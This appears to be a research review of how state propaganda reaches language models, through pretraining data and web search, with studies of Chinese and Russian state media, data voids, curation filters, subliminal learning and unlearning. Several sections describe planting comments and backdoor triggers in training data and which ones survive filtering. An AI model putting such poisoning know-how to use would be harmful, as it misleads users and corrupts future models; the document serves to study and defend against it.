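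There were 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the total. The share ranged from 3.3% to 24.0% among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, and was close to the average among pages about football or the weather. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so most of the wording had spread to other parts of the web.

Matching pages outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. The ratio was 12 to 1 when the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, which is the fairer comparison because other sites copy Wikipedia too.

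An open dataset doesn't show what companies train on, so the researchers tested whether commercial models had seen the same wording. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state text and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each. The models closely reproduced the second half for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They did so at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages, although the state phrases were less predictable. The models had therefore very probably trained on this wording, but completing the phrases doesn't show that the wording affects their answers to other questions.

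### The effect on an open model's answers

Waight and colleagues tested for such an effect by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model trained on very little Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets about similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then fine-tuned all three copies and the original model on the same English instructions, and used an OpenAI model to judge which of two answers to a question about China was more favourable to the Chinese government.

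After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original to questions in Chinese almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. After 64,000, when asked whether China is an autocracy, it described the country as a democracy. A copy trained on the same number of ordinary web pages still called China autocratic. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles.

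This is direct evidence that a state's account of itself can still influence a model after some post-training, but the researchers didn't compare the effect before and after fine-tuning, so their results don't show how much of it remained. A win rate of 80% measures how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much.

The experiment's conditions also favoured the state's account. Llama 2's earlier training data contained little Chinese text, and the scripted articles came after the rest of pretraining. Waight and colleagues caution that recent examples probably influence a model more than earlier ones, and that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. Their model also received much less instruction fine-tuning than a commercial assistant does.

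### Differences between languages and countries

If commercial models have absorbed Chinese state media, they should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one to a question in Chinese and the other to the same question in English. The researchers translated the answers so that the assistants couldn't tell which was which. The assistants found the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 75.3% of the time when the subject was China and 52.8% of the time when it was not.

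With a model as the judge, the figure for China was 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. For OpenAI's models, it was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Larger models kept less of a planted preference after fine-tuning in Graf and colleagues' experiment, but these results are another reason not to assume that size protects a model. The comparison is loose because commercial models of different sizes may also differ in their training data.

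The gap also appeared with questions from real users, taken from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In half of a sample of Chinese-language political requests to ChatGPT, the user wanted text for a school essay or a work task. A slanted answer could end up in documents that other people read.

The sixth study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. In countries with less media freedom, models were more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. In countries with the freest media, models showed little difference between the two or were slightly less favourable in the national language. The pattern didn't appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so the models weren't more positive about every government in those languages.

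Waight and colleagues acknowledge that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own". People writing in Chinese may view China more favourably than those writing in English, with or without a government script. That could explain the gap between languages, but not why scripted news influenced Llama 2 more than other Chinese news about similar events. The Llama 2 experiment can't show what happened inside a commercial model. The argument is strong because state influence could explain all six results, while each alternative explains only some.

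In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the same researchers write that they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past.

### The same tests on newer models

Companies had effectively retired the models in the paper by the time it appeared in May 2026, so the team repeated the audits on newer ones. Messing, one of the paper's authors, reports that models tended to favour a government more in its own country's language when that country had less press freedom. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

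All nine newer models in the *Model Audit*, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was the more favourable one in only 59% of comparisons, but its English answers also described China's political system in the government's own terms. Because comparing one model's answers across languages can miss a slant present in both, the *Cross-Model Audit* compared different models' answers in the same language. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

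Comparing a model's answers across languages is a poor way to measure slant if the model favours a government in every language. DeepSeek is a Chinese company subject to Chinese regulation, so its model's answers may reflect the company's post-training as well as text from the web. An audit of the finished model can't separate these influences.

Messing also found that newer models completed far more of the state phrases than older models did, though some of this increase may come from changes in the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the team told newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for older models. The team counted a match anywhere in the output, so longer answers had more chances to match. The comparison with ordinary web phrases is more reliable because both went through the same test, and newer models still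 completed the state phrases at least as often as the web phrases.

The team also changed how it treated refusals. In the paper, a refusal went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost, but the new audits leave out questions that the model refused to answer. The change matters most for models that often refuse. In the *Cross-National Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%.

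### State media elsewhere on the web

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, the October 2026 dataset cited earlier for its Uyghur figures, extends the search for state media beyond China. Li, Haider and colleagues extracted 118 million articles in 114 languages from two large training collections built from Common Crawl. They included public broadcasters such as the BBC, and separated editorially independent outlets from those under state control.

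In English, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. That sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media of all kinds fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19% over the same period. Multiplying these shares gives a clearer picture:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

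The main change is that the independent outlets nearly disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp shift after 2024 to publishers blocking web crawlers, which independent outlets did much more than controlled ones. Part of the change comes from applying 2025 outlet labels to every year. With 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%. The dataset also leaves out private newspapers, so it doesn't show how much independent news of all kinds remains.

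State media accounts for a larger share of pages in languages with little web text. The share is 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian, but only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. The Chinese figure is lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found because it includes only pages on the outlets' own sites, while theirs also includes copies elsewhere.

One side's account of events can be much more common than the other's, even in a language with plenty of text. For a case study, Li and colleagues used about 216,000 English articles from Russian state media and 4,000 from Ukrainian state media. More than 1,100 of the 1,476 topics in these articles contained facts from the Russian side alone, but in the two countries' own languages, both sides covered almost every topic. If a model learns roughly how common each account is, it could give English readers a version of some minor events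 that is closer to Russia's, unless private news outlets covered them too.

To see which archived text a model had learned, DFRLab checked three other sources besides the RT article that Llama 3.1 405B Base completed almost word for word:

- **Doppelgänger**, a long-running Russian influence operation, ran a site called Reliable Russian News. Its archived pages are the ones mentioned earlier that the model did not reproduce.
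- **Glassbridge**, a network of Chinese public relations firms, republished state media on sites that loaded their articles with scripts. Common Crawl's program doesn't run scripts, so it archived empty pages, and the model showed no sign of having learned the articles.
- **Press releases** on Glassbridge sites used ordinary text. The model reproduced one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about an Iraq War documentary almost word for word. The release also ran on PR Newswire, so the model may have learned it there.

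DFRLab's test can confirm that a model trained on a passage, but a failure to recite the passage, as in the Doppelgänger result, doesn't rule out an influence on the model's answers. Models memorise only a small part of their training text, mostly passages that appear in it many times. Common Crawl had archived the RT article repeatedly, and the biolabs story was popular well beyond that page. A model could learn a narrative from thousands of different articles without being able to recite any of them.

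### The Pravda network and the data void rebuttal

The Pravda network's roughly 150 sites published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether leading chatbots would repeat the network's false claims. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, debunked them in 48.2%, and gave no clear verdict in the rest.

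The test couldn't show where the chatbots' claims came from, because a chatbot that searches the web can repeat an article published that morning. Many readers still took it as proof that the network had altered the models' training. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the network's articles had entered the chatbots' training data, and Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* made the same claim.

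DFRLab later found that Common Crawl held only a few dozen of the network's English articles four months before NewsGuard's report, which makes training on the network's own pages a less likely explanation. It doesn't rule this out, because companies also run their own crawlers. The chatbots could also have learned the same stories from Russian state media, which the network mostly republishes.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) proposed that data voids were a more likely explanation. If someone asks about an obscure claim that only the Pravda network has covered, a search will return the network's pages, whether or not the network tried to influence chatbots.

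They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited the network in 34 answers, four of which used its pages to support a falsehood. About a third of the other 30 presented the pages as one side of conflicting reports, which gives the sites some undeserved credibility.

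All 34 citations came from the ten questions about narrow claims. If citations had been equally likely for every question, about eight would have come from the other three, which were about widely debunked claims. This pattern supports the data void explanation, but three questions are a very small sample.

The study provides less evidence about the effects of training. A model that had learned a story from the network in pretraining could repeat it without citing anything, so citations mainly measure what the search returned. The low rate of false answers is better evidence against a strong effect of training, but search might have hidden such an effect by supplying corrections. Alyukov and colleagues describe their audit as preliminary, and they did not test the chatbots with search switched off.

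### Which sources chatbots look up

Data voids don't explain everything that chatbots retrieve. In *LLM grooming, measured*, a report for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) studied what AI assistants told voters before Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. They examined 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

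These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so a data void can't explain their use. Most were openly Russian state media or institutions, and the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile-state citations. The rate was 20.9% in Russian-language answers about Sweden's election the same year, so the problem isn't limited to Latvia.

The rate didn't rise as the Latvian election approached. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute it mainly to the assistants' choice of sources rather than to a coordinated campaign. A steady rate is evidence against a last-minute campaign, but not against the long-term influence of a large Russian-language state press. The assistants' answers were generally factual, and the 34.6% figure measures exposure to state sources, not the share of answers that were false. The assistants rarely identified these sources as state media.

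An earlier audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found in October 2025 that almost a fifth of chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine cited sources attributed to the Russian state. According to Riddle, an online publication about Russia, the topic of the question mattered a lot, but its language made little difference. This seems to contradict the importance of language, but ISD tested only English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. A search engine has less reason to return Russian-language state media for questions in these languages than for questions in Russian.

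The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) shows how language models can respond when a question falls into a data void. The Index, which assesses disinformation on news sites, chose claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media hardly covered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%, including answers that reported the claim with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34%).

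For example, GDI asked the models whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral gave a different answer each of the eight times GDI asked, ranging from saying there was no evidence of a capture to stating plainly that Russia had taken the town.

These rates are far higher than the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found, mainly because GDI picked questions that no reliable source had answered. GDI's results show how chatbots handle such questions, but not how often ordinary users would see the claims.

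### Telling training from retrieval

Neither a repeated falsehood nor a gap between languages is enough to identify the route. Waight and colleagues attribute the gap between Chinese and English answers to training, while the Latvian study found a gap between Russian and Latvian in what assistants looked up. Several tests can help tell the two apart:

| Test | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
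| Switch off web search and ask again | A narrative that remains doesn't depend on current web pages | The question itself may suggest the narrative |
| Give the start of a distinctive passage, with search off | A model that completes it probably trained on that wording | Reciting a passage differs from presenting it as true |
| Compare the claim's date with the end of the training data | A claim that is newer than the data must have another source | An older claim could have come by either route |
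| Block the suspected sites and ask again | A narrative that disappears probably depended on those sites | One that remains may come from other sites or from training |

A benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language used the first of these tests. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the benchmark tested 60 models in three languages with 75 questions about 14 Russian propaganda narratives. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that the models had no web search or other outside help. Claude models did best, while Mistral's were in the bottom third.

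Since the models couldn't look anything up, the differences must come from the models themselves. But some questions assumed that a falsehood was true or pushed the model to produce one, so a poor score could reflect a tendency to agree with users rather than a stored narrative. The judge was also a Claude model, although disinformation experts had checked its scoring. The benchmark can't separate the effect of pretraining data from that of later training.

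When a claim is very recent, its date can show whether a model learned it in training or found it online. On October 20, 2026, a fake video accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published 13 days later, reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated the video's false claims. The companies would hardly have had time to train new models on the story and release them, so the tools almost certainly found it online.

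When GDI applied an exclusion list of 191 sites to Claude's search, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to 1 of 34. But the number that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Other sites may have carried the same claims, or the model may have accepted what the question implied. The test was also too small, at 34 answers, to detect a modest benefit.

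Researchers can also test retrieval by changing the documents a model receives without changing its weights. Li and colleagues did this with questions about 251 disputed territories. Giving models Wikipedia articles usually made their English answers agree more often with Wikipedia's account of who controls a territory. Giving them state media reduced agreement in 8 of 16 comparisons and increased it in only 2. When each question came with articles from the country associated with its language, the answers also differed more between languages, especially if those articles were written in English for foreign readers. A model can therefore give a state's version of a dispute without having learned it in training.

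### How long each kind of influence lasts

A narrative that a model retrieves through web search lasts as long as the search keeps returning it. Blocking the site can end it at once if no other site carries the story, but otherwise it can persist for years, because later training doesn't affect web pages. Replacing the model may not help either, since the new one could find the same page.

Blocking a site doesn't change what a model has already learned. If RT deleted its biolabs article, Llama 3.1 405B Base could still complete it. Only further training can weaken a learned narrative, though search may hide it, as it did in Slocum and colleagues' models.

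The pattern that Waight and colleagues found reappeared in the next generation of models. What a model has learned goes out of use when its company retires it, but the newer models could have learned the pattern afresh from more recent copies of the web.

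## What filtering the training data can and cannot keep out

Blocking a website stops a chatbot from looking up a narrative there, but the next model can still learn the narrative from its training text. Developers can try to prevent that through curation, which means selecting, filtering and rewriting documents before training. Routine curation discards most web pages, but it seems to discard planted text at nearly the same rate as ordinary text. Filters aimed at one subject can keep a model from learning specialised knowledge. One developer used such a filter against Russian state propaganda, but did not measure whether it changed the model's answers.

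### From web page to training corpus

To estimate how much planted text gets through curation, Graf and colleagues followed simulated comments from web pages to the final corpus. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The first factor comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in a 2025 Common Crawl archive, 3.4% of which had comment sections. The researchers replaced existing comments in the archived copies with planted ones of about 37 words, then ran the same tools developers use. They posted nothing on real sites.

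Text extraction turns a page's code into plain text and drops menus and other clutter. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The pages then went through three filters from the Olmo 3 pipeline:

| Filter | What it removes | Pages that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Blocklisted addresses, odd lengths, too many symbols, heavy repetition | 28.8% |
| Language | Pages that are probably not in English | 40.4% |
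| Quality | Pages that score below a threshold for their topic | 47.1% |

Multiplying the three pass rates gives the final factor, 5.5%. Removing duplicate documents made no further difference, presumably because the pages around the comments all differed.

The result could easily be several times too high or too low for a particular developer. In a count broken down by commenting platform, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account. Some sites also have bot protections that an archived page doesn't show. On the other hand, a developer who wants text in every language would not use the English filter, which removes more than half of the pages that reach it.

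The estimate also applies only to comments. Graf and colleagues checked more than a million advertising slots in the same archive and found no text adverts, because adverts load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. Text planted in adverts would therefore almost never reach a corpus built from such archives.

### Why quality filters miss false accounts

A 5.5% survival rate sounds like strong protection, but the filters remove clean pages too. What matters to the model is how common the planted text is in the corpus that remains. When planted pages are rare,

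share after filtering ≈ share before × (survival rate of planted pages / survival rate of clean pages)

The filters kept 5.5% of planted pages and 7.2% of pages with their original comments. Filtering therefore made planted pages only about a quarter less common relative to pages with original comments (5.5/7.2 = 0.76), and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference significant.

Quality filters are typically classifiers trained to recognise text resembling Wikipedia or educational material. They measure how a document is written and cannot check whether it is true. They also give each document a single score, so a false comment can enter the corpus as part of a good article. In one test, a page passed easily despite a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. Rewording comments over several rounds did not significantly help them get through the filters, which suggests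 that the rest of the page mostly determines the outcome.

Professional state news should pass quality filters more easily than comments do. The 118 million state media articles in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* all come from collections that had already been filtered for quality. Those collections remove duplicates only within each web crawl, so the same article can enter again with the next crawl. Removing duplicates across all crawls would leave 58 million articles. That would weaken narratives that depend on repeated copies, but it would miss reworded versions, which may influence a model's answers more than exact copies do.

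Some developers also have a model rewrite web text in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The planted claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of documents. Random characters meant to make a model produce gibberish survived in 1.2%, and the trigger for a backdoor that elicits harmful answers survived in 6.7%. Rewriting is therefore a poor defence against narratives, though it is useful against crude backdoors. It might strengthen a narrative, since models tend to favour claims in formal prose.

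Graf and colleagues suggest, but did not test, defences based on where text comes from. Developers could filter comments separately from articles, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare copies of a page from different crawls to find newly added text. None of these defences would affect articles that a government publishes on its own sites. Developers have to identify those articles by source or subject.

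### Filtering propaganda by source and topic

The Latvian company Tilde filtered the training data for TildeOpen, an open 30-billion-parameter model covering 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company first removed websites on public and custom blocklists, including Russian outlets under EU sanctions and the Pravda network. The remaining Russian text contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western propaganda, so Tilde sorted that text into 200 topic clusters and deleted those whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of Russian documents.

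Nobody knows whether the filtering worked. Bergmanis and colleagues warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. They did not test it for political bias because, they explain, no suitable tests exist for most of its languages. They also had no unfiltered model to compare it with, since training one would have cost too much. The topic filter covered only Russian text, and a model can learn a narrative in one language and repeat it in another.

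Their case for the filter is also weaker than it looks because it relies partly on NewsGuard's audit, which couldn't separate the effects of training from those of web search. Waight and colleagues' training experiment is better evidence, but it used Chinese state media.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

The strongest evidence that filtering can have a lasting effect comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, with and without text on subjects related to biological weapons. The pretraining filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of documents. In midtraining, the list alone removed 9.36%. Adding a classifier to review the flagged documents reduced that to 4.96%, because many were harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

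The filtered models did no better than chance on hazardous biology questions when they could not compare the possible answers. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtering held up for as many as 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

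Filtering protected only what the models had stored. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it well. Similarly, a model that was never trained on a state's account of a war could still repeat it from a web page. It might be more likely to do so, because it would have stored less information that contradicts the page, but nobody has tested this.

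### Why a narrative is a different target

The biology questions have precise answers that a model can't guess, and the answers appear in a small part of the training text. If a filter removes that part, the model has little left to work them out from.

The narrative that NATO expansion forced Russia into war is much easier to reconstruct. Its main ingredients are that NATO expanded, that Russia objected and that Russia invaded, and these appear in nearly every account of the war, including those that blame Russia. The narrative itself also appears in articles that reject it. To keep a model from ever producing it, a developer would have to remove almost everything about the war, which would make the model useless on the subject.

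O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar distinction to explain why filtering out toxic text has worked less well in other studies. They suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge but not tendencies that require no specific knowledge, such as toxicity or following a set of principles. A political narrative involves both. Filtering might remove the false claim about American laboratories in Ukraine fairly well, because that claim depends on particular details. A habit of excusing one government probably does not depend on any small set of documents.

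A narrative may also be easier to put back. Training on Waight and colleagues' 6,400 scripted articles was enough to shift the answers of a model that had seen little Chinese text. The two experiments measured different things, so the amounts of text aren't directly comparable. But the result suggests that lack of exposure to a narrative does little to protect a model if someone later trains it on that narrative.

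A realistic goal is therefore a model that knows the narrative and who promotes it, but doesn't present it as established fact. To measure this, developers would have to compare how filtered and unfiltered models answer ordinary questions about the war, because a test of knowledge can't show whether a model presents the narrative as fact.

### Deleting one account or adding another

Suppose that a language has 100 documents about a war, of which 80 give the state's account and 20 give another. If the model learns roughly how common each account is, a developer could reduce the state's share in several ways:

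| Change to the training text | State account | Other account | State share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Repeat the other account 2.5 times | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| Delete 90% of the state account | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| Add 180 documents with the other account | 80 | 200 | 29% |

Repeating documents takes little work, but Bergmanis and colleagues allowed each one to appear at most 2.5 times because models start to memorise text at three or four repetitions. Deletion requires no new writing, but it leaves only 28 documents, perhaps too few for the model to learn much about the war. Adding text for one side keeps the subject well covered, but someone has to write or translate nine times as much as that side already has.

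Deciding whether to filter out state media is hardest in languages where it makes up much of the web. Deleting the state-controlled Uyghur outlets would remove about a tenth of the language's already scarce web text, and probably a much larger share of its news. Deleting everything labelled state media would be even worse in Hausa and Māori, because nearly all the text with that label comes from independent public broadcasters.

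For such languages, adding text looks more promising than deleting text. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples improved models' behavior in scenarios about AI more than filtering did. The added text would have to give a coherent account of its own, because a warning at the top of a document does little to stop a model from learning a plausible claim.

In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added documents containing false biology to midtraining, hoping to make dangerous knowledge even harder to learn. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on questions testing that knowledge. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better. They also think the documents did not instill a coherent set of false beliefs because each was rewritten separately. No study has compared filtering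 out a political narrative with adding text to counter it.

### Who decides what to remove

Choosing which political text to delete can also shape what a model says. TildeOpen's topic clusters grouped documents by subject, not by opinion, so the filter probably also removed Russian-language criticism of the war and writing in support of LGBT rights. A government could use the same method to remove its critics' writing from a corpus.

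Filtering rules that seem neutral can also remove unexpected pages. Deleting every controlled outlet from the English data in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* would remove about 9.2 million American pages, more than the 8.3 million from Russia. The American pages would be removed because the database used for the labels reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled in 2025. Under the previous year's labels, the same rule would have removed no American pages.

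Filters built for other purposes can also remove political views. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared the decisions of pretraining filters and safety classifiers with human annotators' judgements. One annotator objected that a deletion meant "loss of some political points of view". The filters also passed an advertisement for cannabis sweets, so they missed some unwanted text despite removing too much elsewhere.

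Bergmanis and colleagues reply that the unfiltered text is already a product of censorship. Since March 2022, people in Russia who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine have faced up to 15 years in prison, so Russian websites over-represent the government's view. This is a good argument that leaving a corpus unfiltered isn't neutral, but a weaker one for deleting whole topics, because that also removes the few dissenting views that survived the censorship. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost cultural nuance, for example from forums.

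They also argue that EU law obliges them to exclude sanctioned outlets. That may justify blocking those sites, but they chose for themselves which topics to delete. Giving more weight to independent sources would be easier to defend than deleting topics, because it changes the balance without removing a view entirely.

Publishing the filtering rules would at least let others check them. Bergmanis and colleagues described their filter and the reasons for it, but O'Brien and colleagues found that the large developers who had mentioned filtering harmful text did not say precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

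### How a filtered narrative can return

A filter on web pages can also fail because developers train on text from earlier models. When Bergmanis and colleagues fine-tuned TildeOpen for translation, 65% of the examples were news articles paired with English versions written by Google's Gemma 2. An earlier model that has learned a narrative can repeat it in summaries, translations and answers. A blocklist would miss this text because it doesn't come from a state website. A topic filter could catch it if the developer also filtered machine-written text.

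Content filters would not keep out a narrative if a model could pass it on through text about something else. Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the method described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student can become more likely to name cats as its favourite animal, although its fine-tuning data includes neither the teacher's instructions nor any text about cats.

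The effect also occurs with ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased other text, and strict checks confirmed that the paraphrases were faithful. Training on them raised a student model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. If developers have a model rewrite their corpus, checking that the rewriting is accurate might not be enough to keep out that model's preferences.

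However, Nief and colleagues found subliminal learning only when they trained a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA that takes less compute, and not when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on the student's instructions. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same default instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when it had no instructions. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers.

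Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect when training a whole model, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary. They also found a much weaker effect between models that had started from different random weights and trained on different data. Among students whose preference for the chosen animal rose above that of every comparison model, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were copies of the same model. It was 0.8 points when the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed. A developer who trains a new model from scratch on another company's output is closer to the second situation.

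Transfer between different models was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of its text. Developers increasingly use this method in post-training. With it, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and checking the text for references to bears did not prevent the transfer.

A trait can also survive several rounds of copying. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained a model to prefer owls and passed the preference down ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same original model, trained only on numbers generated by the one before. The first model mentioned owls in every answer, the next in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. After the first drop, the rate fell by about 10% per generation on average. When the researchers removed the default instructions,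 the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity still showed traces of the preference. These figures come from only three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their first models produced a lot of usable data.

All these experiments planted simple preferences, mostly for animals. None showed that a story about who caused a war can pass through lists of numbers or unrelated prose. A narrative is more likely to return through explicit statements of it in an earlier model's unfiltered output.

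Developers can test a model for a planted narrative before they train on its output, and record which model wrote each document. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* recommends both. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight fine-tuning tasks it tested, and describes a method that can detect and prevent the transfer without making the student model worse at its task. Nobody has yet tried that method on a political narrative.

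## Attempts to remove a narrative after training

Filtering training data cannot remove a narrative that a model has already learned. Developers can often stop the model from giving an unwanted answer without retraining it from scratch, but experiments show that the information behind the answer usually stays in the weights. This supports part of DFRLab's argument that only a full retrain can help at that point, and that successful propagandists achieve the "permanent compromise of an AI tool". However, DFRLab did not try to remove anything from a model, and the study it cites on the danger, by Souly and colleagues, found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

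### Silenced, outweighed or erased

A narrative is silenced if the model no longer produces it but has otherwise changed little, as when a model refuses to discuss the causes of a war. A narrative is outweighed if the model has learned a contrary account and gives that instead. It is erased if the association between the event and the planted explanation is no longer in the weights, so that the model behaves as if it had never seen the planted text.

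Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give erasure an exact definition. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If a removal procedure works completely, nobody who examines the weights afterwards could tell whether the model had originally learned 1948 or 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer the model learned, θ is its weights, U is the removal procedure, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

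Asking a model ordinary questions can't establish whether a narrative has been removed. After unlearning, Makovska and Fletcher's models still occasionally applied the NATO narrative to an abstract puzzle, much as people may keep reasoning from a claim after they accept its retraction.

### The relearning test

A better test is to briefly retrain the model on related text, and do the same with a model that never learned the narrative. If the first model picks up the narrative faster, some trace of it remained, but if both learn it at the same rate, the first had probably lost it.

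Retraining can show whether a model still holds a narrative only if it doesn't teach the narrative again. Deeb and Roger therefore used facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They tried to remove five groups of 157 facts from a model, retrained it on four of the groups, and tested it on the fifth. If the model recalled the fifth group, it must have still held those facts.

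A model could infer some parts of a political narrative from others, so retraining it on one part could teach it the rest. Researchers could instead plant ten invented stories about unrelated events, remove them all, retrain the model on eight, and ask it about the other two. They could give the same retraining to an otherwise identical model in which no stories were planted, to measure how often a model could guess the answers.

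The test doesn't distinguish a silenced narrative from an outweighed one, since both can return quickly. To tell them apart, an auditor has to look at what the model outputs in place of the narrative. A refusal suggests silencing, while a detailed contrary account suggests outweighing.

A narrative's fast return also doesn't prove that it was still affecting the model's answers. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models to behave in a certain way, reversed the behaviour with further training, and then repeated the original training. The models learned the behaviour faster the second time, even when the reversal had weakened it. This happened with safe answers, with positive or negative sentiment, and with broad misbehaviour learned from narrow examples.

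### Further training on accurate text

The most obvious remedy is to train the model on a better account until it becomes more probable. Deeb and Roger tried roughly the reverse, training Llama 3 8B on wrong answers to questions it could already answer. This reduced its accuracy less than other methods did, and retraining on separate facts restored at least 88% of its accuracy on the facts it had learned in pretraining.

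Deeb and Roger's original facts were true and the replacements were false, but a training update doesn't depend on whether the text is true. Accurate text would therefore probably outweigh a planted narrative without erasing it. Accurate text might work better than the wrong answers did, because Deeb and Roger used several conflicting wrong answers to each question instead of one coherent alternative.

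Developers can train a model on general clean text without knowing which narrative to correct. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested further training on clean data with an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. In one experiment, poisoned images had reduced the classifier's accuracy to 81.7%. Further training on clean images raised it to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% for a classifier retrained without the poison, so it restored about four fifths of the lost accuracy. The same method mostly failed against poison that targeted particular images or made GPT-2 respond to a trigger word.

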